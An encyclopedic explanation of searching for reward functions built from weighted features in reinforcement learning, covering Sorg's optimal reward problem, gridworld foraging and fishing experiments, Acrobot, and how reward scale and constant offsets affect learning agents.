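# Searching for reward functions built from weighted features

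## What is a search over reward functions?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Usually a designer writes the rule that determines the reward, called the reward function, by hand and adjusts it until the agent behaves well enough. A search over reward functions automates the adjusting. The designer chooses a set of possible reward functions and a separate measure of success, lets an agent learn under many of those functions in turn, and keeps the function whose agent scored highest on the measure.

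A compact way to build a space of reward functions is to choose a few reward features, written φ, and make the reward their weighted sum. Each feature is a number that depends on the agent's situation, action or past. Each list of weights, w, defines one reward function, so the search is for good weights. This search is useful because the best weights often reward things that the success measure ignores.

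### A small world with worms and fish

A gridworld from Sorg's 2011 University of Michigan doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, can introduce the vocabulary. An agent moves around a 6 × 6 grid with a few walls. One corner has an endless supply of worms and another has an endless supply of fish. At each time step, the agent moves north, south, east or west, picks up a worm, or eats. It can eat worms where it finds them, but to eat a fish it must bring a worm to the fish corner as bait. It can carry only one worm at a time.

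The grid, the walls, the food and the rules that govern them make up the environment. A state describes the current situation in enough detail to give the odds of what happens next. Here it consists of the agent's square, whether the agent is carrying a worm, and whether the agent is satiated (it has just eaten a fish), hungry (it has just eaten a worm) or famished (it has just eaten neither). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

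The reward function outputs a number at every step. Sorg's starting point gives 1.0 for eating a fish, 0.04 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. To write this with features, let φ₁ be 1 just after the agent eats a fish and 0 otherwise, let φ₂ do the same for a worm, and let φ₃ be 1 when the agent is famished. The reward is then r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃, with weights w = (1, 0.04, 0).

An agent that chased only the next reward would never carry bait across the grid, so learning algorithms use longer-run totals. They commonly multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a fish 50 steps away adds about 0.61 to the total. A value function gives the discounted total that the agent can expect from each state onward under a given policy. An agent that stands in the worm corner and eats at every step forever gets a discounted total of 0.04/(1 −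 0.99) = 4.

Sorg's agent learns by Q-learning, an algorithm that Watkins described in 1989. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a, which estimates the discounted total that will follow if the agent takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b)]

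The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves toward the new evidence. Suppose α = 0.1 and the whole table starts at zero. Eating the first worm raises the entry for eating in that state from 0 to 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. The next time the agent steps into that state from a neighbouring square, the entry for the step rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.004, or about 0.0004. Repeated updates spread the value of food backward across the grid, one square at a time. The exploration rate ε is the probability that the agent takes a random action instead of the one with the highest entry; Sorg mostly used 0.1.

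The table's initial values affect how much the agent explores. If the table starts at zero and ordinary steps carry a small negative reward, every action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it has not tried, so it explores. Adding a constant to every reward therefore changes early behaviour, even though it does not change the best policy in an unending task. Q-learning converges on that policy if it has unlimited time and a suitably shrinking learning rate, but an agent that runs for only a few thousand steps may never reach it.

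### One function with two jobs

In the standard set-up, the rewards for fish and worms serve two purposes. They guide the agent, because Q-learning updates the table to favor whatever earns reward, and they measure its performance, because the designer adds them up to see how well the agent has done. Sorg's thesis starts from the observation that one function need not serve both purposes. The designer of a chess program cares about games won, but a reward that arrives only at the end of a game gives a learning algorithm little to work with. So the designer might also reward the agent for taking the opponent's queen. This can help guide the agent, but using it to judge the program would be a mistake, since it would give credit for queens captured in games that the program lost.

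Once judging and guiding are separated, the designer can keep the judging function fixed and adjust the guiding function like any other part of the agent. The judging function is called fitness, F, and it scores a history, the full record of one agent's interaction with one environment over its lifetime. In the fishing world, F is 1.0 for every fish plus 0.04 for every worm, with no discounting, so a fish in the last hundred steps counts as much as a fish in the first hundred. Only the agent's learning uses the discount factor.

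### The optimal reward problem

Both the word "fitness" and the formal problem come from biology. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked what makes a reward function good for a learning agent if only fitness counts in the end. Animal behaviour suggests that the answer is not simply fitness itself, because selection works through reproductive success yet has produced animals that find many other things rewarding. In a longer journal article, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry rats preferred exploring unfamiliar spaces to eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window.

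Their definition of an optimal reward can be put in one line:

r* = argmax over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], where E ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩

R is the space of candidate reward functions; with weighted features, each r in R corresponds to a weight vector w. A is the agent, meaning its learning algorithm and all its settings apart from the reward, and A(r) is that agent with r as its reward function. E is an environment, and P is the distribution of environments in which the designer wants the agent to do well. The tilde means "is a random draw from". The angle brackets stand for one lifetime of the agent in E, during which it learns from r, and h is the resulting history. F turns the history into a single number. The symbol 𝔼 averages that number over everything left to chance: which environment is drawn, which moves fail, and which random actions the agent takes. Argmax selects the candidate with the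 highest average.

F scores the whole history, including the agent's clumsy early behavior. An agent that spends most of its life discovering an excellent policy can therefore score below one that quickly settles on a decent policy. The optimal reward also depends on everything else in the formula, so the fishing world has an optimal reward only for a given agent, lifetime and space R.

The definition allows F to be any function that assigns a number to a history, and A to be any agent that uses a reward to guide its search for good behaviour. In the 2009 paper, the reward depends on the agent's state. The journal article lets it depend on the entire history and allows environments that the agent cannot fully observe. Sorg uses a single environment instead of a distribution and shows that this loses no generality, since a distribution over environments is equivalent to a single environment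 that begins with a random draw.

Solving the problem by simulation takes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent learns under one candidate reward for one lifetime. The outer loop restarts the agent with a fresh table in newly sampled environments, averages the fitness over those lifetimes, and moves on to another candidate. Testing a thousand candidates for 200 lifetimes each, at 10,000 steps a lifetime, takes two billion steps. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, identify the inner loop with learning and the outer loop with evolution. They propose a method without the outer loop because running both takes so much computation.

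The two loops learn different kinds of knowledge. Suppose the worms and the fish changed corners from one lifetime to the next. Fixed rewards for being satiated or hungry could still make fish worth looking for, since that holds wherever they are, but couldn't encode their location. Q-learning would then find the right corner again in each lifetime. Singh and colleagues made this division their central hypothesis, and their gridworld experiments supported it.

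The formula assumes a fixed environment. When many agents learn at the same time, each is part of the others' environment, so the fitness a given behaviour earns keeps changing. Abrantes and colleagues point out that the optimal reward then changes too, and the outer loop has no fixed point to converge to.

The optimal reward problem differs from inverse reinforcement learning, which observes behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it, in order to learn what somebody wants. In the optimal reward problem, the designer has already written down what they want as F, and needs to find a reward that will get this particular agent to score well on F.

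### Why the optimal reward cannot do worse than fitness

The obvious candidate is the fitness-based reward, r_F, which rewards the agent directly for events that raise fitness, so that its rewards over a lifetime add up to its fitness. In the fishing world, its weights are w = (1, 0.04, 0). Singh and colleagues require R to contain r_F. In their Q-learning experiments, they also count as fitness-based any reward that gives one value for fitness-raising events and a lower value for everything else, because the choice of those two values affects how the agent explores.

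Write J(r) for the expected fitness of the agent under r. Then

J(r*) ≥ J(r_F)

follows at once: r* has the highest J of anything in R, and r_F is in R. The proof uses no fact about learning, and it would hold for an agent that learned nothing. As Sorg notes, it also holds when the agent discounts its rewards and the designer does not.

A result that follows this easily guarantees little. The two reward functions may tie, and they do tie for an agent that can always find the best possible behaviour. Only bounded agents, whose memory, foresight or lifetime falls short, can gain from r*. The inequality is also about averages, so r* may do worse than r_F in a particular environment. And if the designer leaves r_F out of R, perhaps because the chosen features cannot express it, the search may return something worse than r_F.

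A more practical problem is that a search returns the candidate that looked best in a finite number of lifetimes, which may not be the true optimum, r*. Suppose r_F has a true expected fitness of 100, a thousand other candidates all have 99, and each estimate has random error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest score among the thousand will typically be about 105, so the search will almost certainly return one of them instead of r_F. The designer will seem to have gained five points but will actually have lost one. Even without noise, a search can go wrong if r_F is not among the candidates it tests.

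Singh and colleagues acknowledge that finding the true optimum is usually intractable. They write r̂* for the reward their search returned, and say that their arguments need only rewards that are better than others. Sorg uses the same notation. So a report that a reward found by search beat the fitness-based reward is an empirical finding about those two rewards, and it needs its own evidence.

### Where the idea came from

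Researchers were evolving agents' internal sense of good and bad well before anyone wrote down the formula. The usual starting point is evolutionary reinforcement learning, a 1991 algorithm that Ackley and Littman (1992) presented in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. Each agent had two neural networks. One chose actions, and the other evaluated the results and trained the first. Evolution set the starting weights of both networks, but learning during an agent's lifetime changed only the action network. Batali and Grundy (1996) later reviewed this work in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* and remarked that the evaluating network had a fairly easy task, because its inputs included the agent's health and energy, which determined which agents reproduced and which died.

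Batali and Grundy made the task harder in their own simulations. Their worlds had sixteen states and four actions, and the agents received no input indicating which states were good for fitness. In some of these worlds, the agents evolved fairly accurate evaluations with systematic distortions that often improved behaviour. This was an early hint that the best internal reward may not match fitness exactly.

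In *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, Uchibe and Doya (2008) applied the idea to three small, wheeled physical robots called Cyber Rodents. The robots searched for battery packs in a field of 6 by 5 metres and "mated" by exchanging software genes over infrared. The experimenters fixed the rewards for recharging, mating and avoiding collisions, and used them as constraints on learning. Evolution added rewards for seeing a battery pack or another robot, which led the robots to approach what they saw. Without the constraints, a robot that maximised its evolved reward only wandered.

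Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2008), in *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, used evolution to tune extra rewards together with settings such as the learning rate and the discount factor, first on a simulated car task and then on a foraging robot. The extra rewards were potential-based shaping rewards, which can speed up learning but leave the optimal policy unchanged. Singh and colleagues call this the study closest to theirs. A shaping reward can help an agent reach the policy that the original reward already favours, but it is of limited use to an agent that will never reach that policy and would do better to aim at another one. The optimal reward problem does not require the optimal policy to stay the same, so a candidate reward function may change what the agent is trying to do, provided that fitness goes up.

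## How do features and weights define a space of rewards?

With k reward features, every candidate reward has the form

r(s, a, h) = w·φ(s, a, h) = w₁φ₁(s, a, h) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a, h)

where s is the current state, a is the action and h is the history so far. The dot is shorthand for the weighted sum. Only the weights change during the search, so each candidate reward is a point in k-dimensional space. In the fishing world k is 3, and the fitness-based reward is the point (1, 0.04, 0).

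The reward is linear in the weights, but a feature can be any calculation, such as a squared distance or the output of a neural network. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) therefore treats the linear form as no limit on which rewards a designer can express. Once the designer has chosen the features, however, they limit which rewards the weights can produce. With one feature for fish and one for worms, no weights will give a bonus for eating a fish straight after a worm, so the designer would have to add a feature for that sequence.

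Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let features also depend on the next state and on variables inside the agent. Current work still uses the same linear form. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) uses it to describe families of tasks that differ only in the weights w, and *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) assumes that the weights are unknown.

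### Tables and histories

A designer may find it more natural to write the reward as a table, with one number for each kind of situation. This is a special case of the linear form. Each number is the weight of an indicator feature, which is 1 in the matching situation and 0 in all others. Exactly one feature is 1 at any step, so the weighted sum is that feature's weight. The three hunger levels of the fishing world make a table with three entries.

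Singh and colleagues used a larger table in a gridworld where the agent had to open boxes to find food. The reward depended on whether the agent had just eaten and on whether each of two boxes was open, half-open or closed. Only seven combinations could occur, so w had seven entries.

A table with one weight per state can get very large. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used a grid of 128 × 128 squares, which would need 16,384 weights. They divided the grid into 64 blocks and used one indicator per block. This made the space of rewards much smaller, but every square in a block must have the same reward.

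Features can also depend on what happened earlier. With the feature "has not visited this square in the last 50 steps", the same action in the same square can earn different rewards at different times. The foraging experiment below relies on a feature of this kind.

### Why only the direction of w matters to an exact optimiser

Suppose that an agent follows a fixed behaviour π, meaning any fixed rule for choosing actions. The discounted total reward it can expect is

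𝔼[Σ γᵗ rₜ] = 𝔼[Σ γᵗ w·φₜ] = w·𝔼[Σ γᵗ φₜ] = w·μ(π)

The first step substitutes the definition of the reward. The second moves w outside the sum and the average, which is allowed because the weights are the same at every step. The remaining factor, μ(π), is a list of k numbers that Abbeel and Ng call the feature expectations. Its first entry is the expected discounted total of φ₁ under π, and the other entries are the same totals for the other features. The argument applies to any features, including features of the history.

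The fishing agent that eats worms forever has μ = (0, 100, 0) when γ = 0.99, so w = (1, 0.04, 0) gives a value of 4, as before. Under w = (1, −0.01, 0), the same behaviour has a value of −1, which we can calculate from μ without running the agent again. With a table of rewards, μ is a discounted count of visits to each entry. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) works out this link for tables of states.

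*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* uses this shortcut to evaluate a stored policy under any w with one multiplication. It relies on successor features, which are the same expected totals counted from a given state and action. A search over rewards cannot avoid simulations this way, because the agent's behaviour changes when w changes.

An exact optimiser is an agent that always finds the behaviour with the highest w·μ. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every behaviour by that number and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the agent's choice depends only on the direction of w. Every weight vector except w = 0, which has no direction, can be rescaled to length 1. The designer can therefore restrict the search to vectors of length 1, which form the unit sphere. With two weights the sphere is a circle, and a single angle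 θ describes each candidate as w = (cos θ, sin θ).

### Five behaviours on a circle

As a small example of such a search, suppose there are two features and an exact optimiser can choose among five behaviours.

| Behaviour | μ | Fitness | Angles of w at which the agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 3 | −90° to 33.7° |
| B | (6, 6) | 5 | 33.7° to 71.6° |
| C | (0, 8) | 4 | 71.6° to 180° |
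| D | (0, 0) | 0 | 180° to 270° |
| E | (4, 4) | 9 | none |

The boundaries are the angles at which two behaviours tie. A and B tie when 10w₁ = 6w₁ + 6w₂, so w₂/w₁ = 2/3, an angle of 33.7°. B and C tie when 6w₁ + 6w₂ = 8w₂, so w₂/w₁ = 3, or 71.6°. When both weights are negative, the agent chooses D because it does best by collecting neither feature.

Fitness is therefore a step function of the angle. It is 3 from −90° to 33.7°, then jumps to 5, drops to 4 at 71.6° and drops to 0 at 180°. The agent's expected reward has no such jumps. Between 33° and 34° it falls from 8.39 to 8.33, while fitness jumps from 3 to 5. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the best achievable w·μ as a surface made of flat pieces joined at their edges, and fitness jumps at those edges. Within a step, a small change of angle leaves fitness the same, so it doesn't help the designer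 decide where to look next. B, the best behaviour available, occupies only about a tenth of the circle, which affects how much computation a search needs.

No direction selects E, even though it has by far the highest fitness. Because μ(E) is two-thirds of μ(B), E's value is always two-thirds of B's. If B's value is positive, B beats E. If it is negative, E's value is also negative, and D beats E because D's value is 0. If it is zero, one weight is positive and the other negative, so A or C wins.

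A picture makes this more general. Plot the five values of μ as points and stretch a rubber band around them. The region inside the band is the convex hull of the points. A, B, C and D are its corners, and E lies in the interior. Maximising w·μ amounts to sliding a straight line across the plane in the direction of w until it is about to leave the region, and the last point it touches is always on the boundary. (In multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent has several goals at once, "convex hull" has a narrower meaning. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses it for just the policies that are best under some w.)

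E can be chosen only at w = 0, where all five behaviours tie. An agent that picked one of them at random would have an expected fitness of 4.2, which is better than A or C but worse than B. The best reward in this space therefore yields a fitness of 5, although one behaviour has a fitness of 9. The space also contains no reward that matches fitness. Matching A would require w₁ = 0.3 and matching C would require w₂ = 0.5, but with those weights E's reward would be 3.2. The guarantee that comes with including the fitness-based reward therefore does not apply here.

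Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning have long known about this limitation, and *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions it only for completeness. They also know that letting the agent choose between behaviours at random is a partial remedy. For example, a sixth behaviour with μ = (8.5, 2) would have more of φ₂ than A and more of φ₁ than B, but no w would select it because it lies just inside the line that joins them. If the agent instead chooses at the start to follow A with probability 0.625 and B otherwise, it gets (8.5, 2.25) on average, which equals the sixth behaviour on φ₁ and exceeds it on φ₂. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states the general result that, once policies may be random, linear weights can reach every policy that no other policy beats on all objectives at once.

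The remedy doesn't help E, because B has more of both features. In multi-objective work nobody would want E, because the features are the goals. In a reward search the features only serve to steer the agent, and the fittest behaviour may need a moderate amount of each. In the boxes gridworld, for example, Singh and colleagues found rewards that led agents to keep both boxes open more of the time than the best reward did, but those agents did not stop to eat.

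The designer can make it possible to select E by adding a feature that distinguishes it from the other four behaviours. If φ₃ had a total of 1 under E and 0 under the others, w = (0, 0, 1) would select E. Even without a new feature, an agent that is not an exact optimiser might end up at E, since it can settle on behaviours that do not maximise w·μ.

### Foraging for a hidden worm

Singh and colleagues searched a two-feature reward space for an agent that was far from an exact optimiser. Its world was a 3 × 3 grid in which each row was a corridor with a dead end on the right. A worm lay at one of the three dead ends. Eating a worm added 1 to fitness and left the agent satiated for one step, and a new worm then appeared at random at one of the other two dead ends. The agent could observe only which square it was on, whether it was hungry, and whether there was a worm on that square.

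The agent learned a model of this world by counting. If three of its ten tries of an action in some state had led to a particular next state, it put the probability of that next state at 0.3. It assumed that an action it had never tried would change nothing. After every step it planned with this model until its Q-values settled, then took the action with the highest value, breaking ties at random. The model treated the agent's current observation as the full state, so it left out important information from the agent's recent path, such as the fact that a dead end that was empty a moment ago is still empty.

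The reward was r = w_F φ_F + w_c φ_c. The first feature, φ_F, was 1 when the agent was satiated and 0 otherwise, so w = (1, 0) was the fitness-based reward. The second was a recency feature,

φ_c = 1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. Repeating an action immediately gives 1 − 1/1 = 0. After a gap of 2 steps the feature is 0.5, after 10 it is 0.9, and after 100 it is 0.99. A positive w_c thus rewards the agent for doing what it has not done lately.

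To find good weights, the researchers sampled directions on the unit circle adaptively, placing samples closer together in the parts that needed a finer look. They tested w = 0 separately. With no reward, every action has the same value, so the agent moves at random.

Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 sampled environments, the fitness-based agent ate 1.086 worms and the random agent ate 60.51. The agent using the best direction found, w = (0.147, 0.989), an angle of about 82°, ate 408.70.

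The fitness-based agent did so badly because it tended to eat once and then get stuck. Its model recorded that food had appeared where it ate, so it kept trying that place, but no new worm could appear there until it had eaten somewhere else. The random agent at least kept moving. With the recency reward, the agent got less reward for returning to a place it had just visited, so it moved through the corridors systematically.

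The weights look lopsided for an agent whose purpose is to eat. Eating a worm gave a reward of 0.147, while taking any action the agent had not tried for just two steps gave 0.49. Eating still needed its own weight because, as Singh and colleagues point out, an agent sitting on a worm would otherwise eat only when it happened not to have tried eating lately.

Sorg and colleagues ran the same weights for 200,000 steps and measured 0.0745 worms per step, or 745 per 10,000. This rate was higher than in the shorter lifetimes, while the random agent's rate was the same. The rewarded agent may have improved because its slow start counts for less in a long run. An agent that kept track of which dead ends could still hold the worm managed 0.1153 per step. The agent with the recency reward reached about 65% of that rate, using a model that could not predict where the food was.

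None of this follows from the five-behaviour picture. An exact optimiser with w = (1, 0) would eat worms about as fast as the world allows, so 0° would be an excellent direction for it, but the actual agent did worse with that reward than with no reward at all. The designer of a bounded agent has to run it to learn what a given w will do.

Scale invariance did carry over, though, which justified searching only the unit circle. Two copies of the foraging agent, one with twice the weights of the other, would behave identically if they had the same luck. They start with the same model, so every Q-value in one is double that in the other, and both take the same action. They then see the same result and update their models in the same way, and this continues for the whole lifetime. In the version in Sorg's thesis, however, the agent treats values that differ by less than 0.0001 as equal, so weights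 of a millionth would act like zero. On the unit circle, the weights can't all be that small.

The exact direction of the weight vector can also have little effect on fitness. In another of Sorg's experiments, which had three features, the search returned w = (0.267, −0.963, 0.047) with a fitness of 0.0895 per step. Rounding the weights to (0.25, −1, 0.05) gave 0.0896.

### When adding a constant changes behaviour

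Adding the same constant c to every reward also looks harmless. It is equivalent to adding a feature φ₀ that is always 1, with weight c. In an unending task, the discounted total of φ₀ is 1/(1 − γ) under every policy, so all values shift by c/(1 − γ) and the best policy stays the same. A table of rewards already allows these shifts without φ₀, because its indicators always add up to 1, so raising every weight by c adds c to every reward.

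Many tasks are divided into episodes that end when a certain event occurs, such as the agent reaching a goal. The discounted total of φ₀ then depends on the episode's length, which varies with the agent's behaviour, so the constant acts as a bonus or penalty for each extra step. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, give the example of a gridworld with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, where the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 1 to every reward makes all policies equally good, and adding 2 means the agent gains by never reaching the goal. *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning* (2014) warns that shifting rewards downward instead pushes agents to end episodes as fast as they can.

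Adding a constant to every reward can affect an agent that is still learning, even in an unending task. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding c to the rewards is equivalent to leaving them unchanged and lowering the initial Q-values by c/(1 − γ). In the fishing world with γ = 0.99, a shift of −0.05 therefore has the same effect as starting the Q-values at +5 instead of 0. Eating worms forever is worth only 4, so the agent's estimate for the worm corner will fall below its estimates for actions it hasn't tried, and it will keep exploring. A positive shift makes the agent stick to what it already knows.

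Sorg tuned this constant for each lifetime length in the fishing world, keeping the gaps between the rewards for fish, worms and nothing the same. For lifetimes under about 40,000 steps, the best constant made the reward for worms slightly positive. For longer lifetimes, the best constant made it slightly negative, which helped the agent avoid settling for worms when it had time to learn to fish.

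The boxes experiment had a similar result. The best fitness-based reward in one condition was 0.7 for having just eaten and −0.005 at all other times. The best one that used exactly 0 at other times did much worse. At γ = 0.99, shifting every reward by −0.005 is equivalent to changing the initial Q-values by 0.5, which is large compared with their actual range of −0.001 to 0.001. Singh and colleagues had defended limiting rewards to the range from −1 to 1 on the ground that adding a constant never changes optimal behaviour, but their own results show that it can change how well an agent does in a lifetime of 10,000 steps. By contrast, their foraging agent planned until its values settled, so its initial values did not matter, and every fitness-based reward gave the same policy.

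Naik and colleagues showed how large the effect can be with a Q-learning agent that managed a queue, accepting or rejecting jobs that paid 1, 2, 4 or 8. In each of five versions, they added a different constant (−8, −4, 0, 4 or 8) to every reward, then subtracted it when they scored the agent. The learning curves differed substantially among the versions. They were similar when the agent used reward centering, which means estimating its average reward and subtracting it from each reward as it learned. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) likewise found that centering removed the harm a large offset did to agents that use neural networks.

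Some designers deliberately add a constant to every reward. In a maze where the agent was rewarded only for reaching the goal, Sun and colleagues found that a negative constant helped a Q-learning agent more than a standard bonus for visiting rarely seen states. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) applies the idea to an agent that adjusts the settings of an evolutionary algorithm while it runs. If the agent uses Q-learning, the search should include the constant as one more weight.

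### When scale matters

Like the foraging agent, an agent that uses Q-learning from a table of zeros behaves the same when its rewards are doubled, because every entry in the table doubles too. Scale does affect other agents, such as one with a softmax policy, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. If two actions have Q-values 1 apart and τ = 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time. Multiplying the weights by 10 raises this to more than 99.99%, and dividing them by 10 lowers it to 52%. With a fixed temperature, the length of w therefore sets how consistently the agent pursues its reward. For this reason, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses softmax policies separately from optimal ones when working out which rewards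 lead to the same policy. A search for such an agent has to cover the length of w as well as its direction, or treat the temperature as another setting to tune.

The scale of rewards also matters when training neural networks, because larger rewards produce larger updates. Sun and colleagues note that multiplying the rewards by k leaves one common training method unaffected only if the designer also divides the learning rate by k. Some agents rescale their rewards automatically as they learn, which partly solves the problem.

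Reward clipping is a cruder way to keep rewards in bounds. It replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below −1 with −1, so scaling up the weights can defeat the designer's intention. With the original fishing weights, (1, 0.04, 0), clipping has no effect. If the weights are multiplied by 10, the agent receives 1 for a fish and 0.4 for a worm. If they are multiplied by 25 or more, it receives 1 for either, so it has no reason to carry bait across the grid.

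## Why not simply reward the agent for fitness?

A designer who can measure an agent's fitness could use it as the reward. Many designers use a different reward, even though any other takes extra work to find and makes the agent pursue something the designer does not ultimately want. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose reward combines the gripper's closeness to an object, its contact with the object and the object's height, although the designer judges the robot only by how reliably it picks the object up.

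Sorg and colleagues argued in 2010 that a reward other than fitness helps when the agent is bounded, whether by its memory, model, planning depth, learning rule or lifetime, and that the right reward depends on which of these limits the agent has. Sorg concedes in his thesis that this shouldn't obviously work, because an agent that is bad at maximising fitness will generally be bad at maximising other things too. The new reward has to be one that this agent can pursue well, and pursuing it has to raise fitness as a side effect. The recency reward met both conditions for the agent that foraged for a hidden worm.

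### Six kinds of agent

To make the claim precise, Sorg and colleagues separate the reward from the agent's other settings, such as its learning rate, planning depth and algorithm. The designer can keep the usual settings, look for the best ones the available computer can support, or imagine the best ones with no limits. Combining these three options with two choices of reward gives six agents, all judged by fitness.

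| | Usual settings | Best affordable settings | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based reward | A | B | C |
| Best reward in the space | D | E | F |

Moving right or down in the table gives the designer more options without removing any, so expected fitness cannot fall. Therefore, A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E. The definitions do not determine whether B or D is higher, that is, whether it is better to tune the settings or the reward.

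Sorg and colleagues conjectured that the benefit of a separate reward disappears for an unbounded agent, so that C and F perform equally well. (They wrote E and F, but their reasoning concerns C and F.) Sorg's thesis states the result as fact, and it follows almost directly from the definitions. "Without limits" allows any rule for turning histories into actions, including the one with the highest expected fitness. C can use that rule, so F can't do better. A separate reward therefore has less to contribute as computers improve and designers can use better settings.

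For bounded agents, the claim is that E is often strictly better than B. This needs evidence because the definitions guarantee only that E is no worse. Finding the best settings within the agent's limits usually takes too much computation, so the experiments compare A with an approximation of D. The designer might therefore have gained as much by tuning A's settings.

### Looking a few steps ahead

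In one experiment, Sorg and colleagues varied a single limit, the number of steps d that the agent could plan ahead. They reused the three corridors of the hidden-worm world but let the agent observe the worm's location. The agent again learned a model by counting, and it calculated the value of each action from

Q_d(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a) + γ max_b Q_{d−1}(s′, b)]

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, T is the model's estimate of their probabilities, and Q₀ is zero everywhere. The agent took the action with the highest Q_d and broke ties at random.

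The worm's reward can be up to eight steps away: six moves from the end of the top corridor to the end of the bottom one, one step to eat, and one to collect the reward for being satiated. If the reward is more than d steps away, every plan appears to have no value under the fitness-based reward, so the agent wanders at random. A recency reward gives the plans different values, so the agent explores systematically until the worm is within range.

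For each planning depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the best weights on eating and recency, using lifetimes of 10,000 steps. They compared the resulting reward with the fitness-based reward over 200,000 steps, averaging 200 trials. At depth 0 the choice of reward made no difference, because an agent that does not plan does not use its reward. It also made no difference from depth 8, because the fitness-based reward already led to optimal behaviour. At depths 1 to 7 the gains were large, and in some cases the better reward improved performance as much as at least two extra levels of planning. An agent that examines every sequence of its five actions must examine 25 times as many sequences to plan two levels deeper.

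Sorg and colleagues expect the benefit to peak at some intermediate level for other limits too. The reasoning about the two extremes applies generally, but the size of the gains between them comes from one very small world.

### Swinging up an arm

Acrobot is a standard test problem that the researchers did not design. Two rods hang end to end from a fixed joint, and the agent can apply torque only at the joint between the rods. The agent must swing the free tip more than one rod's length above the fixed joint. Fitness was minus the number of steps the agent needed to do this 50 times.

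The agent used Q-learning. Angles and speeds vary continuously, so it could not keep a separate table entry for every state. Instead, it divided each into k bins and shared what it learned among similar states. Coarse bins let the agent apply what it learns to more states but hide important differences between them, so the best k is hard to know in advance.

The candidate rewards had the form r = w₀ + w_h h, where h is the height of the tip, which ranges from −1 to 1, with the goal at 0.5. The fitness-based reward is w = (−1, 0), a penalty of 1 per step. The best reward the search found was about −0.1 + h at every resolution. It improved fitness at every resolution except the coarsest, k = 2, where the agent's value estimates were too crude for it to use the height.

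This experiment partly answers the objection about tuning. From many starting values of k, changing the reward raised fitness more than choosing a better k did. But the researchers did not tune the other settings, such as the learning rate.

The Acrobot reward would be a poor choice for a much better agent. It is positive whenever the tip is above 0.1, and the episode ends once the tip passes 0.5. Sorg and colleagues used no discounting here, so an agent able to hold the tip between those heights could collect reward forever. But the Q-learning agent finished sooner with this reward than with the penalty.

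### A reward for each length of life

A short lifetime also limits the agent. Sorg studied this limit in the fishing world, where the Q-learning agent quickly learned to eat worms but needed about 12,000 steps to learn to carry bait across the grid and fish.

Each of Sorg's candidate rewards assigned one number to each of the three hunger levels. Each number could take 39 values: zero, ±0.01 to ±0.1 in steps of 0.01, and ±0.2 to ±1 in steps of 0.1. He searched for the best combination separately for every lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in increments of 1,000.

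| Lifetime in steps | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish | Main source of fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | Zero | Worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Worms |
| 26,000 to 50,000 | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fish |

When the agent's lifetime is in the middle range, the best reward punishes it for eating fish, even though fitness counts a fish as worth 25 worms. The agent has time to discover fishing but too little time left to benefit from it. With longer lifetimes, the best reward punishes the agent for eating worms, even though eating them raises fitness, because it needs them as bait.

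The switch between 25,000 and 26,000 steps fits a rough calculation. An agent that eats a worm at every step earns 0.04 per step, or about 1,020 over 25,500 steps. To match that, an agent that spends its first 12,000 steps learning to fish must earn about 0.076 per step over the remaining 13,500, or one fish every 13 steps. This rate is plausible because the two corners are at least five moves apart, so a round trip with one step to pick up a worm and one to eat takes at least 12 steps.

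The agent with the fitness-based reward and a tuned constant did not switch to fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. The agent with the searched reward had higher fitness at every lifetime, by a small margin up to 25,000 steps and by about 450 points beyond 40,000. Because the search chose among 39³ = 59,319 candidates, lucky estimates could explain some of the small early lead, but not the later gap or why the agent with the searched reward started fishing at much shorter lifetimes.

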